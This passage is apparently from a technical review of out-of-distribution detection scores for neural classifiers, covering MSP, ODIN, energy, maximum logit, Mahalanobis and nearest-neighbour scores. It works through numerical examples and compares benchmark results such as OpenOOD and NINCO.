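The second quantity, $r$, measures how close the other classes' logits are to the largest one. It is near 0 when one class dominates and reaches $\log K$ when all $K$ classes tie. The maximum-logit score is $-m$ and the energy score is $-m - r$. MSP gives the same ranking as $r$ alone, because $-\log p_{\max} = r$. For the logits (4, 1, 0), $m$ is 4 and $r$ is only 0.07, which is why energy and maximum logit often give nearly identical results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that energy and MSP use $r$ with opposite signs, so a larger $r$ makes an input look more anomalous under MSP and slightly less anomalous under energy.

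### ODIN, step by step

Liang, Li and Srikant proposed ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Its first ingredient is the temperature:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 10, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (0.4, 0.1, 0) and the largest probability falls from 0.936 to 0.415. Adding 10 to each of the original logits gives (14, 11, 10), and the largest probability at this temperature is still 0.415. Salehi and colleagues describe a large temperature as turning the softmax score back into the logit space, but the score still depends only on the gaps between the logits and not on their overall level.

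Temperature helps because it can change how inputs rank when the gaps between their largest logit and the others follow different patterns. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats, cars and trucks gives a photograph of a dog the logits (10, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look rather like cats, and gives an unfamiliar image (5, 1, 1, 1). At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.88 for the dog and 0.95 for the unfamiliar image, so the dog looks more anomalous. At a temperature of 10 they are 0.39 and 0.33, so the unfamiliar image correctly looks more anomalous. As the temperature grows, the score depends increasingly on the average gap, which is 7.3 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues observed the dog's pattern in a real network, where the logit for "dog" was close to the one for "cat" and far from those for vehicles. With only two classes there is a single gap, so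 temperature changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

The second ingredient is a small change to the input. The full procedure is:

1. Run the input through the network and find the class with the largest probability at temperature $T$.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to every input value, such as each pixel.
3. Move every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the probability:

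$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\right)$$

4. Run the altered input through the network and take minus its largest probability at temperature $T$ as the score.

The alteration raises the log-probability by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images. If two images both start with a probability of 0.37 but have gradient sums of 200 and 50, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 raises the first to 0.45 and the second to 0.39, so their scores now differ. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

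The energy score can also include a temperature parameter, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it made detection worse, and they recommend leaving it at 1. At high temperatures the energy score approaches minus the average logit plus a constant, so it no longer depends on which logit is largest.

### Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on images, text and speech. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 separated their own test images from photographs of scenes with AUROCs of 95% and 91%. A classifier of handwritten digits had an AUROC of 96% against other handwritten characters but 85% against printed ones. A classifier of film reviews reached 95% against reviews of other products. When the unfamiliar inputs came from held-out topics, the AUROC was 95% for a classifier trained on 40 news subjects and tested against 12 others, but only 75% for one trained on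 15 newsgroups and tested against five others.

For speech, they mixed recordings with noise from airports, cars, restaurants and other places. MSP detected the noisy versions with AUROCs of 98 to 100%, and Chinese speech with an AUROC of 85%. Because the speech network predicts "blank" for most frames, they had to leave out the blank logit when computing the softmax.

Their paper warns that the probability taken alone is a misleading measure of confidence, which later users of MSP sometimes forget. The digit classifier's top probability averaged 91% on random noise, but it still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90% because the digits usually scored even higher. A CIFAR-100 classifier with no evidence for any class should give each one 1%, but its average top probability on noise was 77%. An alarm set to trigger below 50% would miss most of these inputs, so the threshold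 has to be based on the scores of normal data.

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's first speech experiment, adding noise more than doubled the network's errors. For a second experiment, they trained a different network to label one short frame at a time, and its error rate was 29.7% on the ordinary test set and 30.4% on distorted speech. MSP's average AUROC was now 80%, and just 68% for restaurant noise. An extra module, which they trained to recognise artificially noised speech from how well a decoder reconstructed the input, averaged 97%. MSP detects inputs that are hard for the classifier to label, and the noise made labelling little harder. The low AUROC is a serious problem if the goal is to find broken microphones, but much less of one if the goal is only to avoid wrong answers.

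### The gains claimed for the later scores

ODIN's headline result is for a DenseNet, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. When the OOD data were image patches from another collection, ODIN missed 4.3% of the OOD images at the usual 95% setting, compared with 34.7% for MSP. With the same patches and a Wide ResNet, another type of image network, the share missed fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

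*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with many classes. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference (90.22% AUROC against 90.08% for MSP). On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, the average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. Much of that rise came from synthetic blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scenes from new classes, it rose from 61% to 64%.

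Liu and colleagues reported that replacing MSP with the energy score lowered average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and MSP kept the higher AUROC on textures and house numbers. The three largest drops in FPR95, of 22 to 25 points, were on cropped or shrunken scene photographs, compared with a drop of 6.5 points on textures. Zhang and colleagues left resized sets out of OpenOOD v1.5, which probably removed some of the advantage that the original papers reported for ODIN and energy.

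### How the scores rank now

On the two largest benchmarks in OpenOOD v1.5, the AUROCs in per cent are close together:

| Score | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| MSP with a calibrated temperature | 83.7 | 90.8 | 77.1 | 87.6 |
| ODIN | 80.3 | 91.7 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Maximum logit | 82.9 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
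| Energy | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

The later scores do better than MSP on far-OOD data, by about four points on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD data they do roughly the same or worse. The second row uses a mild temperature, usually chosen to make the predicted probabilities match the classifier's accuracy, and does better than plain MSP in every column.

Work from 2025 and 2026 does not rank the scores consistently either. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average AUROC of 84.6% for MSP, the oldest score, 84.0% for energy and 83.6% for ODIN. The order changes with the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), MSP misses fewer OOD images than maximum logit on a ResNet-50 (77.4% against 80.4%), but more on the largest version of DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled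 images (56.2% against 44.8%). *Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* finds that energy beats maximum logit on MobileNetV3, a small network, but that maximum logit beats energy on a Swin Transformer.

In *MARVEL* (2026), MSP beat energy by about 2 to 7 AUROC points on three medical image datasets, and distance-based scores by 15 or more. However, all of the scores used a classifier trained with *MARVEL*'s own method, so they might rank differently on an ordinary medical classifier.

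Results vary most for zero-shot classifiers, which compare an image with the written names of the classes instead of learning the classes from labelled examples. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that the energy score had an AUROC of 99.3% with handwritten digits as the normal data but 37.0%, worse than guessing, with ImageNet-1K. Maximum logit had AUROCs of 99.2% and 84.2%. The two scores differ only by $r$, so $r$ must be responsible for the energy score's lower AUROC on ImageNet-1K. With a thousand classes, $r$ can be as large as 6.9, and it can easily outweigh $m$ if the logits vary little from image to image.

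All of these scores still do poorly on harder tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) ran 21 detectors on a new benchmark, and every FPR95 was at least 64.4%. MSP's FPR95 ranged from 70.5% to 85.8% across eight classifiers. Scores based on Mahalanobis distance were the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every classifier.

Many newer detectors alter the features or the weights and then, as Krumpl and colleagues note, typically compute an energy score from the result. A paper that claims an improvement for such a method should also report plain energy on the same network. MSP, maximum logit and energy can all be computed from the same logits, so there is little reason to report only the weakest.

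### Confidence far from the data

A sensible classifier would become less confident as inputs move away from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common kind of network does the opposite. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The argument for networks built from ReLUs runs as follows:

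1. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. As long as none of them switches, every logit is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear function per logit in each.
2. Pick an input and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can never return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually stays in one region for good.
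3. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless the two fastest-growing logits tie, which almost never happens, one of them pulls away from all the others.
4. The gap grows without limit, so the largest softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose the three logits in the final region are $0.5\alpha$, $0.2\alpha$ and $-0.1\alpha$. The largest probability is 0.44 when $\alpha$ is 1, 0.95 when it is 10, and practically 1 when it is 100. With a temperature of 1,000, the probability still reaches 0.95, but at an $\alpha$ of 10,000 instead of 10. ODIN also perturbs the input, but this doesn't help because it moves the input towards higher confidence.

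The energy score, which Liu and colleagues propose as a remedy for overconfidence, also fails in this example. It falls from −1.3 to −5.1 to −50 as $\alpha$ grows, so the input looks more normal the farther away it moves. Energy would flag the distant input only if the largest logit fell as $\alpha$ grew.

Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested the effect in practice by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixel values back to the valid range, more than 98% of the scaled images still had a top probability above 95%. Readings from a faulty velocity sensor have no such limits unless the software imposes them. An engineer can test for this failure by multiplying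 normal readings by 2, 10 and 100 and plotting the anomaly score. If the score falls as the multiplier grows, the detector will miss the worst faults. Checking each reading against the range seen in training catches these faults without a neural network.

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to add noise images to the training set and penalise any confident answer on them. A stronger version also searches around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and penalises confidence there. On CIFAR-10, the average top probability on noise dropped from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, and the AUROC for house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%. Accuracy did not fall. But the AUROC for CIFAR-100 images, which are much closer to the training data, stayed at about 85%. The theorem still holds for the retrained network, and the median factor by which an input must be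 scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose only from 8.1 to 45.3. Networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only near stored points, provably approach equal probabilities far from the data. Hein and colleagues left open how to get the same guarantee for ordinary neural networks. A related remedy is to train on real outliers instead of noise, which has its own drawbacks.

### Two similar classes

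MSP also flags familiar inputs when two known classes look alike. A classifier that distinguishes huskies from malamutes might give a clear photograph of a husky the logits (12, 12, 0), for a largest probability of 0.5. An unfamiliar image with logits (4, 1, 0) gets 0.936, so MSP ranks the husky as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Maximum logit ranks them correctly, since 12 is greater than 4. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer maximum logit for this reason when there are hundreds of classes, many of them similar.

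Sorting the false alarms by their two highest-scoring classes makes the problem easy to recognise, because the same pairs keep recurring. A policy with two equally good actions can produce the same pattern.

Softmax is an even worse fit when several labels can be correct at once, as in a photograph with both a dog and a bicycle, because it makes the labels compete for probability although they don't exclude each other. Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying a softmax to such a classifier gave an AUROC 19.6 points lower than maximum logit. They also tried the average of the logits, which energy tends towards at high temperatures. Its AUROC was 47.9% and 55.5% on two datasets, close to guessing, while maximum logit scored above 90% on both.

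A score that ignores ambiguity can miss classification errors, because ambiguous inputs are often the ones the classifier gets wrong. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier evidence that many methods that beat MSP at detecting OOD inputs are worse at separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. A system that needs a single score to flag both OOD inputs and likely errors may therefore be better off with MSP, even if MSP is slightly worse at OOD detection.

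### Settings tuned to the test

ODIN requires choosing a temperature and a value of $\varepsilon$. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, and chose a pair separately for each OOD dataset using 1,000 images held out from it. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives the method a separate $\varepsilon$ for each test set. A working system has only one $\varepsilon$, which can't be tuned on images of faults that haven't happened yet.

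Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appeared not to matter. Results from OpenOOD v1.5, which uses separate classes for tuning, cast doubt on this. ODIN was meant to improve on the MSP baseline, but its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 82.9%, compared with 88.0% for MSP. *RankOOD* (2025) gives the corresponding FPR95 values as 76.2% for ODIN and 48.2% for MSP. Part of the difference from the original results must come from the harder test data and a different network, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of tuning.

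*Generalized ODIN* chooses $\varepsilon$ from in-distribution data alone. The calibrated temperature in the table above needs no OOD data either, and energy at a temperature of 1 has nothing to tune. All three settings can be chosen without knowing the anomaly in advance, but they may not suit the anomalies that occur.

### New inputs with familiar features

The billboard that the road-sign classifier mistook for a stop sign had logits of 4, 1 and 0.5, which give an energy score of −4.08. The ambiguous sign scores −3.63 and the stop sign in fog −2.96, so the billboard still looks more normal than two real road signs. Ranking the three by maximum logit gives the same result. When a new object strongly activates the features of a known class, it produces a high logit for that class, and any score based on the size of the logits will rate it as normal.

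In a severe test, Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD data. ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%, compared with a drop from 72.9% to 22.7% for the same network on patches from the other image collection. *BootOOD* (2025) describes the same plateau in later benchmarks, across many scores applied after training. The plateau is visible when a set of scores improves on far-OOD data but none of them improves on near-OOD data.

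*CORE* (2026) traces the blind spot to the network's last step, which multiplies the features by a matrix of weights to get the logits. If this multiplication cancels a difference between two inputs, the difference doesn't affect the logits. Suppose the last layer receives two features, one for "red octagon" and one for "printed text", and the weights for the second are all zero because text didn't help tell the three signs apart. A stop sign with features (5, 0) and a billboard with features (5, 8) then have identical logits, so MSP, maximum logit and energy give them identical scores at any temperature. ODIN could in principle separate them, because its gradient also depends on the earlier layers.

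This matters most when the training data are narrow. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors with strong results on CIFAR and ImageNet perform worse when all the training data come from a single domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. A policy trained in only one simulator is in much the same position. In the billboard example, the value of 8 in the second feature shows that the input is out of distribution, and a detector has to examine the features to find it.

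## Scoring an input by the network's internal features

The road-sign classifier computes the features (5, 0) for a stop sign and (5, 8) for the billboard. Its last step multiplies the second number by zero, so both images get the same logits. A feature score uses the whole vector and rises with its distance from the vectors of the training images, so it can detect the 8. Most of the difficulty is in choosing how to measure that distance.

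### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the method that most later feature scores build on. It works on an already trained classifier:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features $f(x)$.
2. Average the features of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$.
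3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

$$s(x) = \min_c \,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

Suppose the nearest class mean is (0, 0) and the two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula then divides each squared deviation by its variance and adds the results. The point (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1, and the point (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. Both points are two units from the mean, but that distance is one standard deviation along the first feature and four along the second, so training images are often that far out along the first and almost never along the second.

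The classes share one covariance matrix because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate one for each class. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer before the logits, and their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet-1K has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so a covariance matrix estimated from a single class can't be inverted, because there are fewer images than features.

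Lee and colleagues justify the method by linking it to the softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They infer that a softmax classifier's features might be Gaussian, but this doesn't follow, since other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. They did find that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output. This shows that the classes form separate clusters, but it is only weak evidence of the clusters' shape.

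### Several layers, and the images that tune them

Their full detector has two more parts. One alters the input slightly to shorten the distance, much as ODIN alters it to raise the softmax probability. The other computes a score $s_\ell$ at several layers $\ell$ and takes their weighted sum, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell s_\ell$, since early layers may retain details that the last one has dropped. Logistic regression sets the weights, using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset used to test the detector.

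The table shows what each part contributes for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data. The middle column is the share of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of normal images.

| Detector | OOD images detected (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| with altered input | 92.3 | 98.3 |
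| with several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The plain Mahalanobis score performs better than MSP but clearly worse than ODIN. It outperforms ODIN only with the additions, which rely on examples of the OOD data.

Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial images, which are normal images altered to fool the classifier, instead of OOD images. The results were mixed, although they say performance was maintained. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, and the share of scene photographs from 90.9% to 56.6%. ODIN, tuned the same way, detected 12.2% and 31.6%. The method's best-known figures therefore come from a detector tuned using samples of the anomalies it was meant to detect.

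*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) follows later practice and computes the distance only in the last layer before the logits, so "Mahalanobis" now refers to both versions.

### A sum over two thousand directions

The squared distance sums contributions from every direction in feature space, including those unrelated to novelty. With two features this hardly matters. With 2,048 independent Gaussian features, a normal image scores about 2,048 on average, with a standard deviation of 64. Suppose the billboard is eight standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in all the others. That direction adds 8² = 64 to its score, which is only one standard deviation of the normal scores, so the AUROC is about 0.76. A detector that used only that direction would separate the billboard from normal images almost perfectly.

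In 2021 Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance to improve near-OOD detection. It fits a second Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to it:

$$s(x) = \min_c D_c(x) - D_0(x)$$

Here $D_c$ is the squared distance to the mean of class $c$, and $D_0$ is the squared distance to the overall mean, using the overall covariance. Suppose two equally common classes have means (−5, 0) and (5, 0) and a variance of 1 in each feature. Across both classes together, the first feature has a variance of 26 and the second still has a variance of 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (5, 4) are both at a squared distance of 16 from their nearest class mean. $D_0$ is 0.04 for the first input and 16.96 for the second, so subtracting it gives 15.96 and −0.96.

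The second input now scores the same as one at the class mean. That is an improvement if the second feature is brightness, which is unrelated to the class. But the billboard at (5, 8) also scores −0.96, which is a mistake. The score misses the billboard's novelty because all of it lies in a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

Class means can be misleading even when the covariance is right. If the stop signs in the training set were photographed some by day and others at night, their features may form two clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them. An unfamiliar input that lands there gets a very low Mahalanobis score.

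*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the means and the covariance. As Salehi and colleagues describe the procedure, it scales every training feature vector to length 1, does the same to the new input's, and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training vector as the score:

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Scaling an input's feature vector (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If the stored training vectors are (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the distances are 0.28, 0.63 and 0.89, and with $k = 2$ the score is the second-smallest distance, 0.63. Choosing a $k$ above 1 prevents a single stray training image from giving nearby inputs a low score. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but it has to store and search the training features. It also ignores the length of the feature vector,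 so (3, 4) and (30, 40) get the same score, which is a drawback if a fault mainly makes the features larger.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, start from the observation that some OOD inputs stand out in the features but not in the logits, and others the reverse. They add a made-up logit for an "unknown" class. First they find the few directions that contain most of the variation in the training features. Whatever part of a new feature vector lies outside those directions is its residual, with length $R(x)$. A constant $\alpha$ brings the residual to the scale of the real logits $z_c$:

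$$v(x) = \alpha R(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c z_c(x_i)}{\sum_i R(x_i)}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{e^{v(x)}}{e^{v(x)} + \sum_c e^{z_c(x)}}$$

The sums in $\alpha$ run over the training images $x_i$. If the largest logit averages 5 and the residual length averages 1, then $\alpha$ is 5. A stop sign with logits (5, 2, 1) and a residual length of 1 gets a virtual logit of 5 and a score of 0.48. An unfamiliar sign with the same logits and a residual length of 2 gets a virtual logit of 10 and a score of 0.99. MSP, maximum logit and energy each give both signs the same score.

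ViM ranks inputs by the sum of $v(x)$ and the energy score, so it is the energy score with a penalty for features in unusual directions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds a simpler hybrid, the sum of the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores. Hybrids helped on textures for many networks but gave no clear advantage on plant photographs or on ImageNet-OOD.

Activation shaping also works on the features, but it computes the score from the network's output. ReAct caps each activation at a ceiling taken from the training data, because a few extreme values sometimes inflate a logit on unfamiliar inputs. If the features are (1, 2, 9) and each has a weight of 0.5, the logit is 6. With a ceiling of 3, it drops to 3. ASH sets most of the smaller activations to zero and scales up the rest. Both methods then usually compute the energy score. The billboard's 8 still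 doesn't affect the score under ReAct, because the last step multiplies it by zero.

### When the covariance is wrong

Dividing by a variance makes the score very sensitive to errors in small variances. If the true variance of a feature is 0.25 but is estimated from the sample as 0.05, an ordinary deviation of 0.5 contributes 5 to the score when it should contribute 1. With thousands of features, these errors add up. Even if the features are Gaussian, when a covariance matrix is fitted to 4,000 images with 2,048 features, new normal images score about twice as high on average as the training images. Comparing the scores of training inputs and held-out normal inputs is therefore a quick test of the fit.

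*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes detectors that sort runs of an inspection system into successes, known failures and OOD cases. Mahalanobis distance found every OOD case at every threshold tried, but it tended to overfit the calibration data and could reject valid runs that looked different.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the variances towards one another. Adding 0.25 to both variances in the first example lowers the score of (2, 0) from 1 to 0.94 and the score of (0, 2) from 16 to 8. This protects against tiny variances but reduces the contrast between common and rare directions. In the inspection study, regularising the matrix reduced the instability but also blurred distinctions the detector needed.

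A model that fits the normal data well doesn't necessarily detect anomalies well, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an experiment on the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 that gradually changes the covariance from the estimated matrix to the identity matrix, at which point Mahalanobis distance becomes ordinary distance. The Gaussian model's fit to the normal data got steadily worse, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. On CIFAR-10, however, Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance clearly beat ordinary distance. Whether dividing by the variances helps seems to depend on the network and the anomaly.

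### The same score on 22 networks

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, measured how much the method's performance depends on the network. They tested 22 published vision transformers that differ in size, pre-training and whether they were later fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For each model, they fitted the class means and shared covariance to ImageNet-1K features and computed FPR95 against five OOD sets, including the hand-checked NINCO.

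Averaged over the five sets, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score ranged from 25.3% for the best network to 56.5% for the worst. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the range narrowed to 26.9% to 45.0%. The average improved for 15 of the 22 networks, including the one that had been worst, which fell from 56.5% to 36.7%. But it rose from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2.

For 21 of the networks, Janiak and colleagues also ran other detectors. The average FPR95 in per cent, where lower is better, was:

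| Score | All five OOD sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| Maximum logit | 49.6 | 63.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| ViM | 37.7 | 51.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.4 | 46.5 |
| Mahalanobis, features scaled to length 1 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3 | 42.8 |

Feature scores do better on average, unlike in OpenOOD v1.5, where Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50 was close to guessing on near-OOD data. But the better score depends on the network. Maximum logit had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance on a BEiTv2 network fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection (25.8% against 43.6%), and a higher one on the large DeiT3 network (65.9% against 36.6%). A paper that tests a single network could therefore favour either family, and the network's accuracy doesn't help to predict which. Large DeiT3 classifies ImageNet more accurately than the network with the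 lowest Mahalanobis FPR95 (85.7% against 83.6%), yet its Mahalanobis FPR95 is 11 points higher.

The gap between easy and hard anomalies is just as wide. With DINOv2, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 1.4% on plant photographs from iNaturalist, 42.4% on NINCO and 77.3% on SSB-hard. Some of the SSB-hard error comes from ImageNet objects that contaminate the dataset, but NINCO doesn't have this problem.

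Janiak and colleagues link these differences to two properties of the normal features. One is the local dimension, the number of directions in which the features spread around a typical point, which they estimate from its 50 nearest neighbours. The other is how steeply the within-class variances fall from the most variable direction to the least. Networks with a lower product of the two tend to have a lower FPR95.

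Their explanation splits the Mahalanobis score into two factors, the squared length of the deviation from the mean and a "stretch" that depends on its direction. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a squared length of 4, but their stretch factors are 0.25 and 4. When the variances differ greatly, normal images at the same distance from their class mean can get very different scores, which may overlap with those of OOD images. A higher local dimension also makes the stretch vary in ways the variances alone don't capture.

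To act on this, they divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a $\beta$ of 1 scales them all to length 1. They choose $\beta$ for each network by tracking the product on normal data, without using any OOD images. This lowered average FPR95 from 40.4% to 37.2%, but setting $\beta$ to 1 gave 37.6%, so most of the gain came from removing the differences in length.

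Networks with a lower product tend to detect better, but the rule for selecting $\beta$ within a network usually picks the value at which the product peaks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship across networks need not determine the one within a network. Their experiments with rotated deviations and altered variances confirm that the stretch factor behaves as the algebra requires, but they don't show that steadier normal scores cause better detection.

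### Features that leave out the novelty

All of these repairs assume that the features capture what makes an input novel. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that nothing in a classifier's training requires this. Its clearest case is a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network could do this without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When dogs served as OOD data, their features almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

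The argument also applies to output scores. A feature score measures whether the features are unusual, and an output score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, but neither directly measures whether the input came from another distribution. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are in-distribution but hard to label, and output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same scores were near chance on the out-of-distribution "striped" images from Textures, which networks often classified confidently. The Textures result may be weaker evidence, because that dataset is one of the OOD sets contaminated with ImageNet objects.

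To measure how much is lost, the paper tests two detectors that use information no real detector would have. The first is a linear classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD features, which still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. The second is a Mahalanobis score restricted to the directions that work best for the OOD set being tested, which gained more than 10 AUROC points on average. So the features often contain useful information that the ordinary distance obscures, as in the 2,048-feature billboard example.

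The most useful directions differ between kinds of anomaly. For a small vision transformer, keeping the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and plants. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM can use only normal data to select their directions, and with transformers on ImageNet-OOD they showed little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis.

Someone can accept most of this critique and still use these scores. The results of Fang and colleagues on learnability imply that no detector built from normal data alone can come with a general guarantee. In practice, the scores' usefulness depends on how often the features contain the novelty, which is more likely when the network has had to learn many distinctions. The critique's own tables support this, since the FPR95 of the energy score on ImageNet-OOD was 77.8% for a ResNet-50 and 46.9% for the largest DINOv2 network. The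 paper recommends extensive pre-training to anyone who uses a classifier for detection.

It also reports that even with the largest DINOv2, the linear classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and it warns that pre-training can include the supposedly unknown classes. ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, and networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K did suddenly better on it with almost no change in accuracy. The best network in Janiak and colleagues' comparison was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so its low FPR95 may be partly due to the same overlap.

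On the other side, the paper overstates its case when it calls the linear classifier's remaining errors irreducible. A detector with a curved boundary might do better on the same features, and earlier layers may contain what the last one lost. Lee and colleagues found that lower layers often detected scene photographs and small ImageNet images better than the final features did. (Those images had to match CIFAR's tiny format, so the lower layers may partly have detected traces of resizing.)

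The critique is right that a feature score can miss differences the network did not need to represent for its training task. This is a reason to distrust a score that was developed on a thousand-class classifier when it is applied to a narrower classifier, or to a policy whose features need only support a choice among a few actions. But it is not a good reason to discard a score that has already worked on the same network and the same kinds of fault.

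### New faults in rolled steel

If training labels shape the features, more informative labels should help to find new classes. Sergin, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels*, using inspection images from hot steel rolling. The images show 14 types of surface defect, which engineers group by shape. For example, black, white and "lite" overfills are vertical marks that differ mainly in colour. The detector must flag a type of defect missing from the training data.

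Ordinary training treats every wrong label as equally wrong. Sergin and colleagues instead give some of the target probability to related defects, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. For example, if the defects are two kinds of overfill and two kinds of crack, a typical setting gives an image of a black overfill a target of 0.91 for black overfill, 0.07 for white overfill and about 0.006 for each kind of crack. This encourages the network to learn what overfills have in common.

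They applied this to three baselines: MSP, ODIN and a Mahalanobis score on the last layer before the softmax. For MSP and ODIN, they also replaced the largest probability with a score that compares the whole prediction with the target. Suppose the network gives black overfill a probability of 0.91 for two images. For the first, it gives white overfill 0.07 and each crack class 0.01. For the second, it gives one crack class 0.07, and the other crack class and white overfill 0.01 each. MSP is 0.91 for both images, but the new score is 0.34 for the first and 0.48 for the second, because a defect that looks like both a black overfill and a crack fits no known group. They kept the Mahalanobis formula and changed only the features, which the new training should cluster more tightly.

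Sergin and colleagues report that better labels improved detection of new faults across several scenarios and baseline scores, so the gain does not depend on one scoring method. A ranking of the three baselines on these images would be less informative, because nobody retuned ODIN for steel. It ran with a temperature of 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0012, values that Liang and colleagues had suggested for ordinary photographs.

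## Scoring an input by density or reconstruction

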